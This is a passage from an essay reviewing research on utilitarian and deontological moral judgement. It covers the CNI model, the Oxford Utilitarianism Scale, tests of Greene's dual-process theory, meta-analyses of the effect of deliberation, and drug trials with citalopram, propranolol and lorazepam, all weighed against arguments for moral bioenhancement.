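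Baron and Goodwin suspect that many participants read the scenarios differently from the researchers. For example, a participant might reasonably worry that a rare virus that causes severe cramps would kill some weak patients. If she gave the medication to prevent those deaths, the model would count her answer as evidence against her sensitivity to consequences. Baron and Goodwin argue that psychopathic traits might likewise affect how people interpret ambiguous scenarios, rather than how much they care about norms or outcomes.

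Gawronski and Ng reply that it isn't a psychologist's job to call answers perverse. They say some people prefer inaction even when everything favours acting, and some don't care much about morality. They also say the critics misunderstand the parameters, which describe patterns in people's answers, not what people were thinking. An analysis of the individual scenarios found that answers followed the intended differences in consequences and norms in all but one, about an abduction, which its creators now recommend leaving out. Critics also called the order of the model's steps arbitrary, since it could just as well put norms before consequences. The model's defenders reanalysed the original data in that order, and all the original results held up.

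The reanalysis answers the worry about order well. The reply about patterns is less satisfying, because it defends the model by making its parameters less informative. If C only describes a pattern in people's answers, then a drug that lowered C might have made people less concerned about consequences, or it might have made them more sceptical of the scenario. For example, Gawronski and Ng report that C fell when outcomes were described as things that "might" happen rather than things that "will", though the participants presumably cared about other people's lives as much as before.

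### Accepting sacrifice and caring about strangers

Even a perfect measure of C would cover only a small part of utilitarianism. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who accept sacrificing one person to save several are also more concerned about everyone's good in other situations. Their four online studies of American adults (194, 283, 190 and 232 participants) used dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which saving several people requires killing one at close quarters.

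In the first study, people who gave more utilitarian answers scored higher on primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29). They were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account (0.25). The link with psychopathy appeared again in the second study (0.22), where participants also said how much of an imagined $100 bonus they would give to a charity for people in poor countries. Those who gave more utilitarian answers would donate slightly less (−0.12), though this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathy. In the third study, participants gave their opinions on views typical of utilitarians, such as that we should help very poor foreigners before compatriots in less need. These opinions had no relationship with how wrong they thought the sacrifices were (−0.03). The fourth study used stories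 in which one choice plainly did more good, such as saving several lives abroad instead of one at home, and again there was no relationship (−0.04).

The link with psychopathy is the less secure of the two findings. It did not appear in the third study, and a correlation of 0.29 means psychopathy scores account for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a later study of psychopathy, cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. So it would be unfair to assume that someone who would push the stranger is callous.

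The lack of a link with altruism is more convincing, because several studies that measured altruism in different ways found none. They can't rule out a weak link, though. The fourth study had 232 people, and its result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17 in the expected direction. That study also let people donate part of a real bonus of up to $1, but the donations were unrelated to psychopathy and even to the answers about doing the most good, so they are probably a poor measure of altruism.

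Kahane and colleagues compare a person who accepts one sacrifice to someone who rejects a religious rule against eating pork. An atheist would reject the rule, and so would many Christians. Similarly, someone can reject one rule against harming people and still have strict views about lying, or think they should only help people close to them.

Many people who would push the stranger off the footbridge aren't giving a strictly utilitarian answer. Kahane (2012) notes in *On the Wrong Track* that when researchers let them choose, nearly all of them call pushing permissible rather than required, whereas an act utilitarian would call it required. He also predicts that hardly anyone would push the stranger to save only two people, although a utilitarian would if everything else were equal. Most people who push probably have the more ordinary thought that it's better for fewer people to die. They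 don't apply this thought impartially either. *Sidetracked by trolleys* cites evidence that people's willingness to accept a sacrifice depends on whether it involves foreigners or compatriots, and strangers or relatives.

### Two dimensions of utilitarian thinking

In March 2017, disability activists stopped the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer from speaking to a student club in Canada because he supports killing severely disabled babies in some circumstances. The club had invited him partly because he had inspired its members to give to charity. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) use the incident to distinguish two dimensions of utilitarian thinking. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people as a means to a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, whether they are near or far.

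The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures both dimensions by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree with nine statements. Four are about instrumental harm, for example that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. Five are about impartial beneficence, for example that you must give up your own leg if that is the only way to save somebody's life in an emergency.

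In the general population, the two dimensions were independent. Impartial beneficence was associated with more empathic concern, stronger identification with all of humanity and more concern for future generations. Instrumental harm was associated with less of all three and with more psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, however, the two dimensions were closely correlated. This makes sense, since philosophers are more likely to have worked out that a commitment to everyone's good could require harming someone.

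*Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* found that the two dimensions were also linked to different views on practical questions. People with high instrumental harm scores were more willing to give some patients priority for ventilators and to relax animal protections to speed up a vaccine, while people with high impartial beneficence scores tended to oppose both.

This makes it hard to judge Persson and Savulescu's proposal by trolley answers. They want people to care more about distant strangers, which is impartial beneficence, but trolley cases mostly measure acceptance of instrumental harm. A drug that strengthened sympathy could plausibly increase impartial beneficence while making people less willing to accept instrumental harm. Its users would send more money abroad and also refuse to push the stranger, and a trolley study would detect only the refusal. Capraro, Everett and Earp's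 *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* points in a similar direction, finding that encouraging people to rely on intuition lowered only their support for instrumental harm.

Gawronski and Ng are less impressed by the scale. When they pooled six studies that used it alongside the CNI model, neither of its dimensions was reliably related to C. Higher scores on instrumental harm went with a much lower N (−0.44), and higher scores on impartial beneficence with a slightly weaker preference for inaction (−0.14). They conclude that people who say they care about the greater good don't necessarily choose accordingly. The result could equally count against C as a measure of utilitarian concern, since someone can want to save more lives in a hospital story without believing that she ought to give away much of her salary.

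Defenders of sacrificial dilemmas reply that they use them to bring two processes into conflict, much as an optical illusion can help psychologists study ordinary vision, and never meant them to identify utilitarians. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, note that the dual-process account treats the two processes as independent, so people might accept a sacrifice either because they reason more or because they are less averse to harm. Using process dissociation in several of their eight studies, which had 4,204 participants in total, they found that better reasoners were more inclined towards utilitarian answers but no less concerned about harm.

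The reply defends the dilemmas well as a tool for studying how people think. It gives less support to Kudlek's conclusion, which is about utilitarian decision-making in general, including how much people give away and whom they help. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study impartial beneficence directly.

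## Does deliberation make people more utilitarian?

Kudlek's argument depends on intuitive judgements tending towards deontological answers and careful reflection tending towards utilitarian ones. These are separate claims, as Kahane points out, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. For example, most people might react to the footbridge case with horror, but an hour of thought might only give them better reasons for not pushing. Kahane and many of Greene's other critics largely accept that deontological answers in these cases come from intuition, but the claim about reflection is much more controversial. Psychologists have tested it by scanning people's brains, distracting them, hurrying them and telling them to think harder.

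### Greene's original evidence

In studies published in 2001 and 2004, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, someone has to inflict serious bodily harm on a particular person. In impersonal ones, such as the switch case, the harm is less direct or comes from redirecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in parts of the brain linked to emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in parts linked to reasoning, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that people use for planning and impulse control.

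This comparison is weak evidence about reflection, because personal and impersonal dilemmas differ in many ways besides how people think about them. The 2004 study also made a better comparison, between different answers to difficult personal dilemmas. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people accepted the harm than when they rejected it. But people use this region in many demanding tasks. Someone might be using it to compare five deaths with one, to suppress horror or just to cope with a hard choice, and it is difficult to tell these apart from a scan.

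Greene also reported that people took longer to accept the harm in personal dilemmas than to reject it, as expected if accepting it requires slow reasoning. After other researchers reanalysed the response times, Greene conceded in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009) that they had "convincingly overturned" his interpretation.

In 2008 Greene and his colleagues gave personal dilemmas to 82 students and made some of them keep track of a series of digits while they decided. This added cognitive load, which should interfere with effortful reasoning but not with automatic reactions. The load slowed down utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, as Greene had predicted. However, the students under load gave utilitarian answers just as often as the others. If people give those answers because they reflect, the load should have made them less common. The students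 under load may have done the same reasoning more slowly, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. People with this damage tend to lose social emotions such as guilt and compassion. The patients were far more willing to accept harm in personal dilemmas than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and several later studies of similar patients had similar results. The studies are small because such patients are rare, but the effect is large.

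The evidence from these patients suggests that an emotional reaction normally holds people back from pushing the stranger. It tells us less about reflection, because someone who feels no horror at pushing may not need to reflect to see that five deaths are worse than one. So it supports the part of Kudlek's premise about intuition, which is the part that matters most for a drug that strengthens feelings.

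In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to encourage reflection by having some people take the Cognitive Reflection Test before they judged the dilemmas. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Those who took the test first gave more utilitarian answers.

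Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, objects that in this experiment's dilemmas, unlike in the footbridge case, the victim would die whatever anyone did. If kidnappers will kill all six hostages unless one hostage kills another, for example, many deontologists would allow the killing, since refusing saves nobody. So even if the puzzles made people more reflective, the reflection may not have made them more utilitarian.

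### Answers that come at once

Kahane also thinks that Greene's experiments did not separate utilitarian answers from counterintuitive ones, since pushing the stranger is both. If choosing to push takes more effort, this may be because people have to go against an intuition, whichever moral theory the intuition favours.

To separate the two, we need cases in which the deontological answer is counterintuitive. The best-known example comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we mustn't lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people think it's obvious that we should lie, and lying also does the most good.

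Kahane and colleagues used both kinds of case in a 2012 brain-imaging study. They counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of 18 other people gave it as their unreflective judgement. Utilitarian and deontological judgements involved similar brain activity when both were counterintuitive, and also when both were intuitive. This suggests that Greene's scans may have picked up the effort of going against an intuition, rather than anything special about utilitarian reasoning.

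Eighteen people is a small sample, though. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, at least 13 would have given the same answer about one time in ten. An answer can also be popular without being immediate. Greene and two colleagues published an experimental reply in 2014 that questioned whether Kahane's deontological answers were really counterintuitive.

Białek and De Neys, in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, looked for utilitarian thinking in people who had no chance to reflect, by giving them dilemmas to judge while they remembered a pattern of dots. In some dilemmas the harm saved more people, so counting lives conflicted with the rule against harming, and in others the two agreed. People who rejected the harm were less confident and found the decision harder when there was a conflict, even while remembering the dots. They seem to have noticed that more people would die if they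 refused.

Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people for two answers to each dilemma. In one experiment, 101 people answered first under time pressure while remembering a dot pattern, then again after considering the case carefully. If Greene's original account is right, people who end up with the utilitarian answer should usually start with the deontological one and correct it. But many of these people gave the utilitarian answer straight away. This is a good test because it compares each person's second answer with their first, though some people may have done a little reasoning while they were still reading.

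Hurrying people doesn't seem to change their answers much either. Tinghög and colleagues (2016) made some of 1,100 people decide under time pressure and the others wait before deciding. They also gave a memory task to some of another 311 people. Neither the time pressure nor the memory task had a clear effect on moral judgement. Patil and colleagues listed the earlier experiments that manipulated people's reasoning, and counted twelve papers that supported Greene's account and ten that did not, including Greene's own cognitive load experiment.

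### Greene's revised account

Wim De Neys argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (2023) that sacrificial dilemmas set two intuitions against each other. In his reply, *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts much of this, conceding that both answers come to mind quickly and that neither is reliably faster. He still thinks that different processes produce them, one more emotional and the other more rational.

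His main evidence is that damage to different parts of the brain has opposite effects. Patients with ventromedial damage accept more sacrifices, while patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, accepted fewer in some studies but not all. Where they accepted fewer, their skin responses and their own reports suggest that strong feelings guided their answers.

Greene also draws on a distinction that Fiery Cushman took from research on learning and applied to morality. In model-free learning, people attach a value to an action based on how it turned out in the past. In model-based learning, they work out what an action would lead to and value the result. For example, a child whose parents tell her off whenever she hits someone may come to feel that hitting is bad, even when it would prevent something worse. Adults have presumably learned to feel much the same about pushing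 people off high places, but hardly anyone has learned to feel anything about trolley switches. This could explain why many people would flip the switch but not push someone.

On this account, the person who accepts the sacrifice also has feelings, since he has to care whether the five people live. He differs from the person who refuses it in thinking about results. Greene adds that such thinking may take little deliberation when the choice is between one death and five.

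Greene's revised theory is more defensible than the original, but it supports Kudlek's argument less. Her argument depends on reflection leading people towards utilitarian answers, whereas Greene now says that thinking about results leads them there, and that people can think this way quickly.

Leda Cosmides and her colleagues think Greene should give up the idea of two processes altogether. They gave people a series of choices about a war, in which killing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Unlike in the trolley cases, people could compromise by sacrificing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers, and most did.

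They also checked whether each person's choices were consistent. Suppose a man chooses to save 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers rather than 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers. He can then save 2 million civilians and 3.5 million soldiers, but chooses to save 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers instead. These choices are inconsistent, because he chose the option he had rejected before over one that is better than his first choice.

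Most people avoided contradictions like this, and the typical person who compromised made none. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue that the mind must be weighing moral values against each other in a single system that finds the best available balance. Greene had replied to their original paper that his theory allows for compromises. They answer that it doesn't explain why the compromises would be so consistent.

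This is a fair challenge to the idea of an emotional alarm that simply forbids harm, since such an alarm would not permit sacrificing half of the civilians. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because someone could reach a consistent set of compromises either by careful thought or by an intuition that already takes the numbers into account. If intuition does this, strengthening it wouldn't necessarily stop people from counting lives.

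### Are better reasoners more utilitarian?

Researchers have also tested whether people who reason well, or who like to think hard, give more utilitarian answers. Patil and colleagues measured both traits in several ways, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, questionnaires about enjoying difficult thinking, and logic problems with valid but hard-to-believe conclusions.

Their results for ordinary sacrificial dilemmas were inconclusive. In two studies, of 1,127 and 109 people, most measures of reasoning were associated with slightly more utilitarian answers, but the average association could easily have been zero. Their studies using process dissociation showed more clearly that better reasoners care more about outcomes but are no less reluctant to harm.

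People who like to think of themselves as rational may also prefer questionnaire answers that sound rational, so Patil and colleagues also used a game. Players choose spaceships that fly to planets where aliens hand out treasure. They can repeat whichever choice earned treasure last time, or work out which ships lead to the planet that is currently giving good rewards. The second strategy takes more mental effort, and players who relied on it more tended to score higher on concern for outcomes. The association was modest and depended on the version of the game.

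These results support Greene, but they are correlations, so they don't show that thinking harder would make someone more utilitarian. Good reasoners also differ from other people in education and many other ways, any of which could affect their moral views. The psychologist Dries Bostyn calls the link between deliberate thinking and utilitarian answers more tenuous than the link between empathy and deontological ones. In four earlier papers, people with more empathic concern were consistently less willing to accept the sacrifice, with correlations of 0.17, 0.28 and 0.30 in three of them. This seems to be because they find the harmful act itself more upsetting, not because they care more about the victim.

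The answer also depends on which kind of reasoning we measure. Byrd and Conway, cited by Patil and colleagues, found that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles were more concerned about outcomes but not more reluctant to harm, while people who did well on logic problems were more concerned about outcomes and more reluctant to harm.

Good reasoners may also reach a conclusion that only looks utilitarian. *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (2015), by Royzman, Landy and Leeman, links high scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test to "moral minimalism", the view that people may either push the stranger or leave him alone. If a researcher asks only whether pushing is acceptable, a minimalist says yes and counts as a utilitarian. This matters for Kudlek's argument, because a population of minimalists would not feel obliged to do the most good.

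### Thinking about reasons

The experiments so far mostly vary how much people think and reveal little about what they think about. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski addressed this in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023). They asked some people to think about the reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions, then compared the two groups using the CNI model.

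*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, a news report (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), describes three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants, who each judged 48 dilemmas. People who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second. Their preference for inaction fell in the first experiment, rose in the second and did not change in the third.

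In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions instead, and they were no more sensitive to norms than usual. The time people spent on their answers did not explain the results either. So looking for reasons, rather than mental effort in general, seems to have made the difference.

This result is a problem for the idea that people reason their way out of deontology. Participants' answers changed, so they were probably doing more than looking for respectable justifications for what they already felt, even though "you shouldn't kill an innocent person" is an easy one to find. But the researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so a group that had to think about the number of lives at stake might have become more sensitive to consequences instead.

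Deliberation can even make people less utilitarian overall. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura asked 119 students about trolley-type cases. The students gave utilitarian answers 52.9% of the time when they relied on intuition, 43.7% after deliberating and 37.0% after discussing the cases in a group. The cases were impersonal, like the switch case, where many people quickly accept diverting the trolley. With more time, some of the students may have started to worry about the person on the side track.

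A hospital committee might have to decide whether to close a small clinic and spend the money on a larger one that would save more lives. After an hour's discussion, a member who at first considered only the number of lives saved might remember a promise to the small clinic's patients, while another who began with the promise might decide that saving more lives matters more. We can't tell from how long they deliberated which option they will favor.

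### Harming people and helping strangers

Nearly all of this research concerns whether people accept harm, which is only one dimension of utilitarian thinking. Capraro and colleagues are an exception. In three online studies with 970 people in total, they prompted some participants to rely on emotion or intuition and others to rely on reason. In the first study, for example, one group read that many people think emotion leads to good decisions, and the other group read the same about reason. Everyone then filled in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The table gives the average scores out of 7.

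| | Participants | Instrumental harm: told to use reason | Instrumental harm: told to use emotion or intuition | Impartial beneficence: told to use reason | Impartial beneficence: told to use emotion or intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 263 | 4.27 | 3.54 | 4.02 | 4.14 |
| Study 2 | 246 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 4.23 |
| Study 3 | 461 | 4.28 | 3.82 | 4.28 | 4.29 |

In every study, people who relied on emotion or intuition accepted instrumental harm less than the other group did, by about a third to a half of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). The two groups' impartial beneficence was practically the same. The difference between the two dimensions fell just short of statistical significance in the second study (p = 0.076) but was clear in the other two studies.

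The instructions are the weak point, because someone who has just read that reason leads to good decisions can guess what the researchers are interested in and may answer as she thinks a rational person would. Harming one person to save several sounds like something a coldly rational person would approve of, whereas giving up your own leg for a stranger doesn't sound especially rational or emotional. Capraro and colleagues recognise that participants may have guessed the purpose, but argue that less transparent methods have had similar effects. The studies also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether intuition lowered people's acceptance of harm or reason raised it.

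If the result is right, it limits Kudlek's argument considerably. Enhancing intuition might make people less willing to sacrifice one person for several, but it wouldn't make them care less about strangers. It also suggests that more deliberation wouldn't make people more impartial, since those who relied on reason were no more impartial than the rest. Capraro and colleagues suggest that favouring friends and family may have been so useful to our ancestors that reasoning can't easily change it.

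Simpson's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, links reflection to utilitarian answers both when people must sacrifice themselves and when they must sacrifice someone else. The self-sacrifice result gives a little more hope, because giving up your own life to save five strangers is much closer to impartial beneficence than pushing a man off a footbridge. Simpson notes that earlier evidence on self-sacrifice was mixed.

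### How large is the effect?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have examined this question. One of them, Rehren's *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In these studies, researchers distracted people, tired them out, hurried them or encouraged them to reflect. On average, reflection moved judgements in the utilitarian direction by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). With an effect of this size, a random person from the more reflective group would be more utilitarian than a random person from the less reflective group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if reflection had no effect.

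Even this estimate may be too large. Small studies with results against Greene's theory seem to be missing from the published record, probably because they were harder to publish. When Rehren corrected for the missing studies, the effect shrank to −0.02 with one method and to −0.11 with another, which tends to overcorrect.

In *Intuitive deontology?*, Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues (2025) combined 731 results from 139 studies and found a small, statistically significant effect in favour of Greene's theory (odds ratio 1.18, confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26). At that ratio, if half of the people who deliberate give the deontological answer, about 54% of those who rely on intuition do.

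The two meta-analyses have consistent results, although only one found a significant effect. A standard conversion turns an odds ratio of 1.18 into about 0.09 standard deviations, which is well within Rehren's interval. Both therefore suggest that deliberation makes people more utilitarian in these experiments by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, if at all.

An effect this small would also explain why individual studies have disagreed so much. A researcher comparing two groups would need nearly 4,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. The studies in Rehren's analysis had about 195 people on average, and the largest had 2,686. We should expect most such studies to find no effect, and some to find an effect in the wrong direction.

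Defenders of Greene's theory might reply that the experiments didn't change how much people reflected. Among studies where a check confirmed a change in reflection, Rehren found a slightly larger effect of 0.11, which was just statistically significant. But studies that combined several methods, and so should have changed people's thinking the most, had an effect of −0.09, in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts.

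They might also say that only personal dilemmas are a fair test, because impersonal ones don't produce a strong enough emotional reaction. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, a later paper, describes converging evidence that intuition favours deontological answers when the harm is direct but not when it is a side effect. Rehren's figures don't support this objection. Studies that used only personal dilemmas had an average effect of 0.03, which was smaller than in the other studies, though not reliably so.

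Rehren points out that most of the evidence for Greene's theory comes from the same sacrificial dilemmas, and many of the same studies, as the evidence against it. A defender could object that these dilemmas don't measure utilitarian thinking well, or that many of the studies were poor. Rehren has some sympathy with both complaints, but anyone who rejects the unfavourable results on these grounds would have to reject most of the favourable ones too.

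Which case people judge affects their answers far more than how long they think about it. In the 42-country survey, the gap between the switch and footbridge cases amounts to an odds ratio of about 4, whereas the odds ratio for relying on intuition is 1.18.

The evidence supports only a weak form of Kudlek's premise. Emotional reactions to harming someone make people reject sacrifices like the one in the footbridge case, and studies of patients with brain damage suggest this effect can be large. Deliberation itself seems to make people very slightly more willing to accept such sacrifices, and may have no effect. Better reasoners pay somewhat more attention to outcomes, but we don't know whether their reasoning is the cause. For impartial beneficence, there is little evidence that intuition and deliberation lead to different answers.

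Almost all of these results also come from imaginary cases. Capraro and colleagues cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, who asked people whether they would give an electric shock to one rodent to spare five others. The shocks were fake, but the participants believed they were real. People's answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did. A tendency that is barely detectable in hypothetical cases might be even weaker when someone has to act, or it might be stronger, because a real animal is much harder to ignore than an imaginary one.

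These small effects also come from experiments that changed people's thinking for a few minutes. A drug taken for years could have a larger effect, especially if it acted on the feelings themselves.

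## What have drugs actually done to moral judgement?

A drug that made people refuse to push the stranger could make them think less, so that they went with their first reaction, or it could make them care more about not hurting anyone without changing how much they think. Kudlek worries about the first effect, since she thinks that utilitarians should count it as a loss when people rely less on reflection.

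Most drug experiments show whether people's answers changed but not why. Researchers usually give healthy young adults a single dose of a drug or a placebo, wait for the drug to take effect and then ask them about dilemmas like the footbridge case. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteers nor the researchers who deal with them know who has taken what. In a crossover trial, each volunteer takes both the drug and the placebo, on different days.

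### Citalopram and the footbridge

Citalopram, a common antidepressant, makes serotonin act for longer by blocking its reabsorption into the nerve cells that release it. In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers a single 30 mg dose and asked them about personal and impersonal moral dilemmas. On other days the same volunteers took a placebo or atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline instead. If citalopram changed people's answers merely by affecting the brain in some way, atomoxetine might have changed them too.

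Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, report that people on citalopram were less likely to accept harming one person to save many than people on placebo or atomoxetine. The difference appeared only in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, and came almost entirely from people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. They suggest that empathic people may start out more averse to harm, and that the drug adds to this aversion. But the trial had only 24 volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so splitting them by empathy leaves about a dozen in each half. Differences between groups that small often disappear when someone repeats the study.

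Siegel and Crockett also describe another way citalopram could have produced the result. Serotonin seems to make animals and people hold back when they expect something bad. In most dilemmas, researchers ask whether a harmful act is permissible, so someone more inclined to hold back is more likely to say no. Siegel and Crockett cite an experiment in which negative emotions made people more likely to say no both when asked whether it was permissible to harm one person to save many and when asked whether it was permissible not to harm him. If citalopram works like this, some of its effect might be a stronger reluctance to act, which would fall under inaction in the CNI model, not norms.

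The same volunteers played the ultimatum game, the money-splitting game from the twin study, and rejected unfair offers less often on citalopram. In an earlier experiment, people whose serotonin Crockett and colleagues had lowered rejected unfair offers more often. In both experiments, people's views about which offers were fair stayed the same.

Citalopram seems to have made people gentler with cheats. This is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who count the readiness to resent cheats as part of the sense of justice they want to strengthen. A single drug can apparently strengthen one part of commonsense morality and weaken another, so we can't assume that a drug strengthens or weakens "moral intuition" as a whole.

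### The price of an electric shock

In dilemma experiments nobody gets hurt, so it is easy to give an answer that sounds good. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real electric shocks and money. They first determined what strength of shock each volunteer found mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the volunteer and sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

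In one trial, 89 people took either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. In the other, 86 people took either 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine, or a placebo.

Crockett and colleagues estimated how much each person disliked causing pain by fitting a model to the choices. Suppose that switching to another option would bring Δm more pounds and Δs more shocks. Leaving out one complication, the model gives the value of switching as

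ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

The harm-aversion parameter, κ (kappa), lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks to earn more, and someone with a κ close to 1 would pay a great deal to avoid one. Each person has one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the stranger. A person nearly always switches when ΔV is well above zero, hardly ever switches when it is well below zero, and might do either when it is near zero. The model also has a parameter for loss aversion, which gives extra weight to lost money and added shocks.

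In this simple version, a person is indifferent when the extra money per shock equals κ ÷ (1 − κ). If someone needs 44p to give the stranger one more shock, their κ is 0.44 ÷ 1.44, or about 0.31. If they need 73p, it is about 0.42. If both people are offered £3 for five more shocks to the stranger, or 60p a shock, the first probably accepts, because ΔV is 0.69 × 3 − 0.31 × 5 = 0.52, and the second probably refuses, because ΔV is 0.58 × 3 − 0.42 × 5 = −0.36.

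Those two prices are the averages that Crockett and colleagues found with placebo and citalopram.

| | Price per shock to the stranger | Price per shock to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 44p | 35p |
| Citalopram | 73p | 60p |

Over the whole session, people on citalopram gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks than people on placebo, and gave themselves about 30 fewer. The drug did not change their sensitivity to pain. Some trials required people to act to add shocks and others required them to act to remove them, and the researchers found that a general reluctance to act could not explain the effect. That answers the worry about holding back better than the 2010 trial could. The effect was also larger in lighter people, who got more citalopram per kilogram of body weight, as we would expect if the drug caused it. The main weakness is that the statistical evidence for the difference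 in shocks to the stranger was only moderate (p = 0.028), and it was weaker still (p = 0.049) when the researchers adjusted for slight changes in mood.

Citalopram may make people give more weight to the pain they would cause, both when they are offered money to shock a stranger and when they consider pushing someone off the footbridge. A utilitarian has no reason to object to someone who refuses the money, since the refuser loses a little cash and the stranger avoids pain, which may well be the better outcome. But refusing to push means that four more people die. A researcher who studied only dilemmas would therefore conclude that the drug makes people worse utilitarians, while one who studied only shocks might conclude the opposite.

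A strict utilitarian would also want people to put the same price on a stranger's pain as on their own. People on placebo instead priced each shock about 10p higher when the stranger would receive it, which Crockett and colleagues call hyperaltruism. A typical person on placebo would take shocks for 40p each but refuse to give them to the stranger for the same amount, even though the stranger's pain is presumably no worse.

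Citalopram raised the prices people charged for shocks to themselves and to a stranger, and left the gap between them about the same. Levodopa shrank the gap so much that people no longer treated the stranger's pain as significantly worse than their own. This made them more impartial in one sense, but it did so by making each person give the stranger about ten more shocks. I doubt many utilitarians would see that as an improvement. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people charge more to hurt a stranger because they can't tell how badly the shocks will hurt someone else, and caution is a sensible response to that uncertainty. The levodopa result (p = 0.040) is also less secure than the citalopram result, and levodopa did not significantly change either price on its own.

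A few smaller studies found effects in the same direction as citalopram's effect on shocks. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* (Hobbs, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) found that healthy volunteers did more to benefit others after a single dose.

### Two drugs that calm people down

If people refuse to push one person to their death to save several others because the thought alarms them, a drug that calms them should make them more willing. *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction with propranolol, a drug prescribed for high blood pressure and anxiety, which blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline and so slows the heart. Twenty people took 40 mg and another twenty took a placebo. Ninety minutes later they rated 15 personal and 5 impersonal dilemmas on a scale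 from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable).

Propranolol lowered participants' heart rates, as expected, but it also made them rate harm in personal dilemmas as less acceptable than the placebo group did. The two groups' ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not differ reliably. Participants who took propranolol were also no less likely to say they would carry out the harm themselves, though most people in both groups said they wouldn't.

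Terbeck and colleagues considered whether propranolol had made people worse at telling large losses from small ones, as it seems to do in some gambling tasks. They thought this unlikely, because it should have changed judgements about the impersonal dilemmas too. They thought it more likely that propranolol, which reduces aggression, increases people's aversion to harming others. If that is right, the aversion doesn't depend on a raised heart rate.

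The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. With twenty people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Terbeck and colleagues reported a difference of 0.72 (p = 0.04) after removing three outlying scores. When a small study finds an effect that is only just significant, the true effect is usually smaller than reported. Each person also took only the drug or only the placebo, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and Terbeck and colleagues called for a crossover trial.

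Lorazepam, a benzodiazepine that reduces anxiety by strengthening the effects of the neurotransmitter GABA, seems to make people more willing to accept direct harm to others in personal dilemmas. Perkins and colleagues reported this in 2013 and found that larger doses had larger effects. Willingness increased both when the harm served the greater good and when it served selfish ends, so they described the drug as making people more ruthless rather than more utilitarian.

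Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, with two crossover trials of 41 and 31 people in Taiwan. Each person took 0.5 mg of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another, and answered yes or no to each dilemma. In the larger trial, people accepted personal harm in 40% of dilemmas on lorazepam and 34% on placebo. In the smaller trial, they accepted harm more often on lorazepam when asked whether *they* might do it (48% against 40%), but not when asked whether other people might (52% against 51%).

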